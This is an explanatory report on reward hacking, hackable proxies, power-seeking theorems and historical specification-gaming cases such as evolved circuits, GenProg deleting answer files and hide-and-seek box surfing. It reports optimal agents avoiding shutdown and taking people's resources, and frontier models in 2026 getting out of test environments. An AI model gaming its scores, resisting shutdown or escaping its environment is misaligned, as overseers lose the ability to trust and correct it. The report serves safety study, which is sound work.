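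Deleting actions, even nine tenths of an agent's tools, does not by itself make a proxy unhackable, so the advice to limit policies is different from advice to delete actions. Theorem 1 holds in every finite environment, whatever the actions do. Deleting some of them produces another finite environment, in which the system can still choose at random among the actions that remain. As long as there are at least two, the set of all its policies has volume, so the theorem still applies. (If an action disappears only in some states, we can treat it there as a duplicate of one that remains.)

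Deletion can still help by removing particular bad options. In the four-action example from the start of the report, the optimiser takes d when every action is available, which gives a true value 7 lower than b. If the designer deletes d but forgets about c, the pair is still hackable and the optimiser takes c, but the true value is only 2 lower than b. Theorem 1 is about whether a proxy can ever rank two policies the wrong way round. Deleting an action can greatly reduce the true value lost to such a mistake without making the mistake impossible.

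Deletion can help in one other way, by making the two objectives agree on everything that remains. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this would work. An AI controls two railway switches, and each can send a train straight on or into a turn. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Switch settings | Value to people | Value to the AI |
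|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI's objective is right about three of the four outcomes, but maximising it causes a crash. Cross and colleagues use this to show how little disagreement is needed for a catastrophe. If a mechanical lock stopped both switches from being set to turn at once, the AI's objective would match people's values exactly on the remaining outcomes, and the AI could safely optimise it as hard as possible, even with random choices.

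A lock works here because someone knows which setting causes the crash. In general, a designer can reliably delete the right actions only if they know where the proxy differs from the true objective. A designer who knows that could often correct the proxy instead, although the lock would still work if the correction contained a mistake.

To benefit from Theorem 2, a designer must limit whole policies, not just actions. A company that lets a system choose between ten tested timetables has done this, as long as the system can't mix them at random. Banning all randomness would also be enough, because a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. But reinforcement learners use randomness to explore, and language models usually generate text by sampling. An agent that writes its own sequence of commands isn't limited to a short list of tested policies.

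### Errors in the world model

Even if a planner's reward function is right, a faulty world model can mislead the planner much as a faulty reward would. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition to this case. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models (rules for what each action leads to), one for the real environment and one used by the planner. The pair is exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ in the real environment but the planner's model predicts the reverse.

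The original proof does not carry over, because expected reward is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of what happens next. An error about the first step changes the predicted state at every later step. The 2026 paper instead examines how small policy changes affect the real and predicted totals. If a small change to some policy raises one total and lowers the other, the pair of models is exploitable. The paper proves that if no such change exists anywhere in a policy set with volume, the two models rank all the policies in that set identically.

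The impossibility result is therefore the same as for rewards. When the policy set has volume, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy as the real environment does, or all the policies are equally good under either the world model or the real environment. The new proof also yields Theorem 1 as a special case.

Theorem 2 has no equivalent for finite policy sets. The paper gives a counterexample with three policies: one earns a reward at every step, another never earns any, and the third earns a reward in one of two states. The third policy ranks between the other two under any transition model, so all world models agree on the ranking. An equivalent of Theorem 2 would require a pair of models that are unexploitable but rank the policies differently, and no such pair exists here. But a planner in this example cannot be exploited, since even a terrible world model would rank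 the policies correctly. The absence of a guarantee does not prove that exploitation is unavoidable on finite sets. The paper leaves open which conditions would rule it out.

The paper does offer a weaker guarantee that holds on every policy set. It ignores small disagreements and counts only those in which the real loss and the predicted gain are both larger than some tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state (the total variation distance), and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Then no disagreement larger than ε is possible if the planner looks no further ahead than the safe horizon

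H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The planning horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ = 0.9, the planner effectively looks ten steps ahead.

Suppose the model's error δ is 0.01 and the designer tolerates disagreements of up to ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step. The safe horizon is then 11 steps. If the error shrinks to 0.0001, the horizon grows to 101 steps, so a model that is a hundred times more accurate lets the planner look only about nine times as far ahead. A rougher rule from the same paper, that the horizon should stay below √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 100 steps.

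Improving the world model does not correct the reward. If the reward is a hackable proxy, a planner with a perfect model will find bad policies that score well on it.

### Leaving out something people value

Theorem 1 does not specify the size of the loss, so a hackable proxy may cause almost none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions, much more specific than those of Theorem 1, under which the loss is certain and can be arbitrarily large.

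In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they can't all be high at once. The designer gives the robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The robot then keeps adjusting the world to increase that objective, taking resources from the attributes left out to increase the ones mentioned.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows what happens if diversity and well-being start high, revenue stays equal to engagement, diversity stays equal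 to well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises both the proxy and the true utility, so someone who checked the results at that stage would conclude that the proxy was a good one. After the true utility peaks, it falls while the proxy keeps rising, and it ends up lower than at the start.

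Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. This is not necessarily a disaster. In the example, the minimum is zero, which keeps the true utility at 14.1. Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation eventually drives utility below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if the attributes' benefits and costs are additive and each attribute brings less and less benefit for its cost. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

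The assumption that all the attributes compete for resources is plausible for a system that can redirect money, attention or raw materials, but a chess engine cannot convert community well-being into better moves. How much harm it does to omit an attribute from the objective therefore depends on what the system can divert.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to restrict what the robot can do. If the robot can improve the proxy only in ways that leave the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitably chosen proxy rises and falls exactly with the true utility. The objective remains narrow, but the robot can no longer reach the harmful states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this restriction is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

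Their other remedy is to let people change the objective regularly. This does not help if the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, because the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes no resources, people can make steady progress by asking for whatever currently brings the most benefit for the resources it uses. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right proxy until all four attributes reach 5, when the designers should stop. The method works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere when they change its objective.

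Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, also examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds the model insightful but too limited in the proxies it considers, because a proxy could be simpler than the true objective and still take every attribute into account. Cross and colleagues show that such a proxy can also go badly wrong. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant might care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals too much weight, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. More generally, they show that for any outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some proxy increases with every attribute but leads the AI arbitrarily close to that outcome, even if people would hate it. They stress that this result does not show how likely training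 is to produce such a proxy.

### From hackable to hacked

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It makes a proxy hackable if even one pair of policies is in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely the system is to find them. The example with four actions shows that a hackable proxy can be harmless. If d is impossible and c carries its penalty of 2, the proxy scores of a, b and c are 1, 2 and 1, and their true values are 1, 2 and 0. Choosing a 70% of the time, b 10% and c 20% earns a proxy score of 1.1 and a true value of 0.9, whereas always choosing a earns 1 on both. The proxy is therefore hackable, but an optimiser that finds the best policy will always choose b, which is also what the designer wants.

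The definition is also symmetric, so a policy that is excellent by the true objective and poor by the proxy counts against the proxy just as much as the reverse. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so there is little cause for concern if its reward ignores climate change. They are more worried about simple policies of this kind, because a system could find one early in training. The proxy would then seem trustworthy until further optimisation led the system away from that policy and the true reward fell.

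Theorem 1 also covers only finite environments, and a neural network with a limited number of parameters may not be able to represent a set of policies with volume. In that case, the theorem does not settle whether the pair is hackable.

Whether a hackable proxy leads to reward hacking depends on which policies the optimiser reaches. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, optimising a faulty proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient training, which makes outputs more or less probable according to their reward. An error about an output that the system almost never produces has a negligible effect. Some errors even help, because training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre outputs, and a proxy that wrongly gives them a very low score can speed up progress towards better ones.

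Other researchers have aimed for standards that a proxy can realistically meet. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the set of proxies that correlate strongly enough with the true reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a faulty reward by comparing the behaviour it produces with that of a reference policy. Under assumptions that include error-free feedback, they prove that the corrected reward becomes unhackable once the learned policy stops changing, but only with respect to the set containing that policy and the reference. Their method worked at least as well as the alternatives in four simulated tasks. With longer training on the corrected rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations,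 but eventually got worse in a task that involved giving insulin to a diabetic patient.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, but argue that future cases may not be. They study agents that maximise a fixed objective based on outcomes and know exactly how their environment works. Under the paper's conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe, because making it safe would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent acting at random on an electricity grid's software would probably never get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with the right level of capability produces valuable outcomes from the same flawed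 objective. If they are right, hackable proxies may have been harmless so far more because the optimisers were weak than because the proxies were good.

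## What changes when the optimiser gets more options?

Adding an option never lowers the best score an optimiser can achieve, since it can ignore the option and do what it did before. But its behaviour may still change a great deal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that when one choice leaves many more outcomes within reach than another, the first is better under most objectives. Their theorems formalise part of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot.

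### One outcome against three

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the robot will stay for good. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can settle in any of them. Its objective gives each of the four rooms a value and ignores everything else. If we draw the four values independently from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is optimal three times in four. With 99 rooms off the corridor, it would be optimal 99 times in 100.

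If the left room stands for shutdown and the other rooms for things the robot might do if it keeps running, most objectives favour avoiding shutdown, although none of them gives survival any value of its own. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. When the player is about to run into a ghost, one move leads to a "game over" screen, while the others keep thousands of possible endings within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

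The argument also works by counting, without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four rooms. The left room gets the 4 in six of them, and a room off the corridor gets it in the other 18. This three-to-one ratio holds for any four different values. The theorems compare such counts and require the larger set of outcomes to contain a copy of the smaller one. They apply to finite, fully observable environments. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward, so what happens on the way to a room doesn't matter.

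Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the average, over many reward functions, of the best the agent can achieve from there. If room values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single room averages 0.5, the best of two averages 0.67 and the best of three averages 0.75, so the right-hand door gives the robot more power. But heading for the more powerful position is not always best. Suppose a road north leads to a village where the robot can settle or travel on to a crossroads with two more villages, while a road north-east leads straight to the crossroads. Going north gives the robot a choice of three villages instead of two, but it is a detour unless the northern village is the best of the three, which happens only one time in three.

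### Objectives are not drawn at random

Designers don't choose an AI system's objective by assigning rewards to outcomes at random. If they make shutdown worth 10 and every other outcome at most 5, the robot goes through the left door however many rooms the corridor has. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some assignments of values much more likely than others. But they reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function that avoids the bad incentives. Designers who score a robot only on chess or coffee have not tried to avoid them, because shutdown then earns the same as an unfinished task.

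As Drexler stressed, trained systems do not necessarily seek reward, so counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that training would produce. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) speculate that different rewards would instil different goals. If so, the counting argument would also apply to trained systems.

### Locking the rooms

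The share of objectives that favour the right door depends on how many rooms are open behind it:

| Rooms open off the corridor | Share of objectives favouring the right door |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 (corridor sealed) | 0 |

Locking some of the rooms weakens the tendency, and sealing the corridor removes it whatever the robot's objective is, so the designers don't need to know that objective. Turner and colleagues' warning also depends on which actions are available: agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". Raising the value of the left room can also keep the robot out of the corridor, but only if the designers get the values right.

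The tendency depends on the number of outcomes the system can reach, which can be very different from the number of actions it has. Adding ten more doors into the left room would not affect it, but a single new tool may make thousands of new outcomes reachable. Deleting most of a system's actions does little to weaken the tendency if the system can still reach every room with the rest.

What the objective ranks also matters. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose every first move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. Four in five objectives that rank only the first moves will favour a fatal one. Most objectives that rank what is on the screen 1,000 steps later will favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more screens than a dead one. Objectives about actions therefore need not create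 any tendency to survive, even with every option available. Turner and Tadepalli find them less worrying than objectives about outcomes, but less useful in practice.

Finally, an option adds to an agent's power only if the agent can find it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going left leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that explores by trial and error will probably find both outcomes on the left and only one on the right. Using the same averages as before, left is worth 0.67 to this agent and right is worth 0.5. If the agent learned the two hidden actions, right would be worth 0.75. A better world model can therefore change which position gives an agent more power, even if its actions and objective stay the same.

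### Rules that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, not just for rules that seek the best outcome. One such rule is satisficing, or accepting any outcome that is good enough. Suppose the four rooms have the values 1 to 4 and the robot picks at random among those worth at least 3. Over the 24 possible assignments of values, each room meets this threshold equally often, so the robot still ends up in a room off the corridor three times in four. The same is true of a robot that always picks the worst room.

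A rule is retargetable if, for every setting that makes it choose the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging that setting gives one or more others that make it choose the larger set. If the left door leads to one room and the corridor leads to three, each setting that favours the left room has three counterparts that favour the corridor. A robot that takes the left door whatever its settings is not retargetable and has no tendency to choose the larger set. But nobody could redirect it to another task either, and much of the appeal of a general-purpose system is that people can redirect it.

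Choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel randomly. A driver with a destination has to keep the car on the road, wherever the trip ends. This is why a system that picks its goals arbitrarily can be dangerous even though, as Marklund and colleagues found, one that picks its actions arbitrarily may be harmless.

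The optimiser's ability to search also matters. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Changing the rewards for the game's items cannot send it elsewhere, because it never finds the items in other rooms. If a better learner stays in the first room because a key there earns more reward than a sword further on, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and so to show the tendency more strongly. In 2022 they said that existing agents were not dangerous because they learned poorly, and that the incentive to avoid shutdown was already there.

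### Options that bring further options

The robot's rooms were fixed in advance, but a real system may be able to increase its own options. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a world of separate regions, where the actions available to an agent in each region depend on the resources it uses there. Some actions also produce resources, which the agent can use for actions in other regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region.

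The main theorem in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" concerns a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility. If the agent can extract resources from that region without permanently losing any of its own, and those resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts something from the region. A mild preference about the region doesn't prevent this if the gain elsewhere is larger than anything the agent could lose there.

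To illustrate, they describe a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a digit. It tries to maximise the number of ones, weighted by region. Suppose region A contains 0000, while region H, where people live, contains 1010, which they want to keep unchanged.

- An agent that values only A burns all four digits in H and uses the energy to turn A into 1111, for a score of 4. If it left H alone, it would have to burn two digits in A to flip the other two, for a score of 2.
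- An agent that values each one in H twice as much as a one in A burns digits in A and turns H into 1111. Its best total is 9, against 6 if it leaves H alone.

The people lose their 1010 in both cases. Neither the agent's indifference nor a strong but wrong preference about their region protects them. If the agent could not act in H, the row would stay as it was under either objective. But blocking harmful actions today does not block them for good if the agent can collect resources that make them possible later.

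Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer critics who expect powerful systems to trade with people or leave them alone. In the model, an agent trades with people only while it gains more from trading than it would from taking their resources. Even if resources are plentiful elsewhere, it will take people's too, unless doing so would use up more than it gains. The model assumes that the agent can work out the best possible strategy and isn't part of the world it acts on, so it can't be used to predict when a real, limited system would start to behave this way.

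### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. An AI that wants to deliver a bottle of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by accumulating resources first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent gets back at least as many resources as it uses to acquire them. Some people reply to Gallow that a superintelligence would have to give up little to gain power. Gallow answers that what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires.

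Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent with random desires would do if it could care about its own actions as well as their results. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. If the choice is between calculating more digits of π and taking over the world's computers, we have no reason to think the agent is more likely to take over the computers unless we know more about its desires or what comes next.

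The result changes when choices come in sequence. Suppose that on each of five days the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first day's prize is the best only one time in five, so the agent will probably wait. Gallow accepts this effect, which is the same as with the two doors, but denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival or power. For example, suppose the agent can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a further choice after each round it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is then more likely to choose the roulette, since most of the possible plans begin with it.

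Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, though Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep them. None of these biases makes a particular act likely. Similarly, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

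I think Gallow is right that the theorems do not show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

 They still help in comparing designs, because Gallow's biases, too, come from the layout of the choices, and designers can change that layout.

### Nine flawed rewards

The theorems describe ideal agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined what trained agents did as they became more capable. They used four simulations: self-driving cars in traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward, trained agents on them using neural networks of very different sizes, and measured how much true reward the agents earned.

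| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
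| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks earned a lower true reward with five of the nine proxies. With four of these, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from smaller systems would miss them. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety.

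The clearest example involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The agent controls some of the cars. Its proxy is the average speed of all the cars, while the true objective includes short commuting times. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake.

Keeping a car from merging can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Suppose, for example, that nine cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road, each with 2 kilometres to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 80 seconds. The average speed of the ten cars rises to 22.5 metres per second, but once the tenth car has waited for ten minutes, the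 average journey time is already 132 seconds and rising.

Small and large networks had the same controls, so stopping on the slip road was in the action set for both. The smaller networks' limited ability to find or represent that policy had protected the commuters. A rule against stopping there or a proxy based on commuting time would have blocked this particular policy.

Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of a larger action set directly, by changing how precisely an agent could control its cars' acceleration. They kept the network size fixed and rounded each command to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. For example, a command of 0.37 becomes 0 with steps of 1 and 0.4 with steps of 0.1. The smaller step still allows every whole-number command and adds many in between.

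Making the steps finer left the proxy reward about the same but led the agent to policies that were worse for the commuters, so the true reward fell. A designer who watched only the proxy would have missed this. In the pandemic simulation, giving the agent better information by testing more people had a similar but smaller effect.

This is fairly direct evidence that a larger action set can make a flawed objective more harmful, but it comes from one simulation and concerns only finer versions of an action the agent already had. The sudden shifts came from the experiments on network size. Pan and colleagues' networks were tiny compared with language models, and the one they chose as a trusted reference for the merging task with the average-speed proxy had a single hidden layer of four units. Similar tasks are still used, for example in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests of reward repair.

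## When have designers misjudged the limits of evolved and trained systems?

Pan and colleagues deliberately put flaws in their rewards, so they were watching for trouble when the larger networks stopped cars on the slip road. Other designers learned which limit they had been relying on only after a system got past it. The cases below run from the 1990s to 2019 and involve small systems that had no information about their designers. Some of these systems could do more than their designers had thought, while others used only the actions their designers had in mind but were given a flawed score.

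### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an attempt to evolve an electronic circuit that could tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a chip whose cells engineers can configure as logic gates and connect to their neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits configured a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. An evolutionary algorithm started with 50 random strings, loaded each in turn onto the real chip, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then bred the next 50 strings mainly from the best, with occasional random changes.

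The nominal action set looked too small for the task, and many people thought it could not be done. The circuit had no clock or other component to time the waves. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. After 3,500 generations the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The run took two to three weeks.

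The finished circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. It also depended on some cells that had no connected path to the output. When Thompson held these cells' outputs constant, the circuit worked less well, perhaps because they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

A logic gate is a group of transistors that behaves like a clean switch only if the designer follows certain rules. The evolutionary algorithm did not follow them. It tried only settings that Thompson had made available, but those settings had effects that a description in terms of logic leaves out.

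Thompson had wanted this to happen, so the people who misjudged evolution were those who thought the task impossible. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996) had argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that evolution could do without many of the constraints that human designers need, though with some drawbacks. Here the drawback was that the circuit suited the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the range of about 10 °C to which the chip had been exposed during the experiment, but its output became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Moving the best circuit to another corner of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution produced a perfect circuit there.

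An engineer could prevent all this by narrowing the effective action set with a clock and the usual design rules. The cells would then behave as pure logic, but evolution could no longer use the effects that had made the circuit so small. Thompson planned to change the objective instead, by scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, run at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly. He pursued the problem in later work, including *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998).

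### The oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a stranger result from Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target rate was 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors, plugged into a board of computer-controlled switches that could connect them in any combination.

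Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. An oscilloscope showed that some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The algorithm was testing the ten transistors on Layzell's parts list together with the switches, the board and whatever signals were in the air.

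The score was also partly to blame. A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so rewarding only oscillation gave evolution nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded any output with a large amplitude, even noise. The score judged frequency from just 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady for that long. Shielding the equipment would have removed the radio from the action set, and sampling for longer would probably have lowered the radio's score.

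Layzell had guarded against one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, by giving credit only for frequencies above 60 Hz. Like other prohibitions, this one covered only the case its designer had thought of.

Bird and Layzell were interested in how organisms acquire new senses, and their experiment had produced a sensor that nobody had designed, so they did not treat the radio as a fault to repair. They knew of only one earlier case, an "electrochemical ear" that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask's device grew iron threads in a chemical solution until it could distinguish two tones. Bird attributes the behaviour of both devices to relaxing conventional engineering constraints.

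### Why it matters where the testing happens

When an optimiser tests its candidates, it can exploit anything that affects their scores, whether or not anybody has described it. In a laboratory, that can include nearby equipment. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to zero volts and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

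Bird and Layzell argue that simulations differ in principle from physical circuits, because the programmer has to specify every way the surroundings can affect a simulated circuit. A simulated circuit cannot pick up radio waves unless someone has included them. A simulation of the evolved oscillators failed to oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance the real circuits were expected to have. The real circuits evidently relied on something the simulation lacked.

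Chess is closed in this way, and its rules are short enough for programmers to get right, so more search cannot take an engine outside them. A physics simulator is also closed, but its boundary is the code as written, which may differ from the physics the programmers had in mind. Anything a coding error makes possible belongs to the effective action set. A simulator can therefore widen the action set for the same reason a laboratory can, although the extra actions come from mistakes rather than from nature.

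A formal game can also lose this protection when programs play it on real computers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas in which students' programs competed at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One student's evolved neural network won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they enlarged their stored boards to include that square.

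The same collection covers GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and counting how many tests each version passes. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and to all the others, which were still broken. The researchers never meant candidates to be able to delete files, but the computer they ran on allowed it. The same problem returned in 2026, when frontier models got out of their test environments.

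### Errors in simulated physics

Lehman and colleagues collected several cases in which evolution found a fault in a simulator. In four of them, the designers had expected the simulated physics to prevent this.

| System | What evolution found | The fault | The repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Sims's swimming creatures | Twitching small body parts very fast | Errors in calculating fast motion added up to free energy | Sims corrected the simulator |
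| Sims's jumping creatures | Knocking two corners of the body together | A collision error threw the creature into the air | Sims corrected the simulator |
| Cheney and colleagues' soft robots | Shrinking to a few cells and vibrating along the ground | The simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies, which sank into the ground before it pushed them out | More damping, a larger minimum body and a different calculation of the time step |
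| Robots in the video game NERO | A wiggle that carried them up vertical walls | A little-known bug in the game engine | The team fixed the loophole |

These repairs removed the extra actions and left the objective unchanged. Sims's creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics, and the NERO robots walked round the walls. This suggests that the error, not a badly chosen goal, had caused the earlier behaviour.

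Such repairs don't always succeed. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this, but the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

In another case, researchers deliberately removed an action from a robot arm that was supposed to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They disabled the commands to open and close its gripper and expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushes. But the gripper could still be forced open, and the algorithm found a way to strike the box so that it pushed the fingers apart and ended up held between them. The arm could then carry the box around.

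In 1996, a change to a simulator accidentally disabled the main motor of a robot arm. The arm still reached its targets by slowly turning its elbow away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. Removing an action had made the search harder but had not prevented the outcome, and the only sign of the fault was that evolution took five times as long.

### Surfing on boxes in hide-and-seek

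*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams that learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders gained 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Both teams could push themselves around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

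After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies once the ramps were locked, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. After 380 million games in total, they were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box and "surfing" on it to the shelter. This worked because an agent could propel itself even when it was off the ground, and if it held the box beneath it, the box moved too. OpenAI, the AI company that ran the experiment, says its team did not know that the environment supported some of the strategies that emerged.

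The seekers' objective and controls had been the same from the start, so surfing had always been in their effective action set. They had not surfed earlier because their search was limited and because they did not need to while the ramps were free. Baker and colleagues found that the agents' progress depended heavily on the amount of data in each training update. With the smallest updates they tried, the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps.

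The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter, so no programmer had to correct the movement command. This defence only partly solved the problem. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward kept falling after they had learned it.

The designers also used the objective, where one might expect walls, to keep agents in a reasonable space. They subtracted 10 points from any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. Baker and colleagues mention hiders that ran away from the environment behind boxes, but don't say whether the penalty was already in force.

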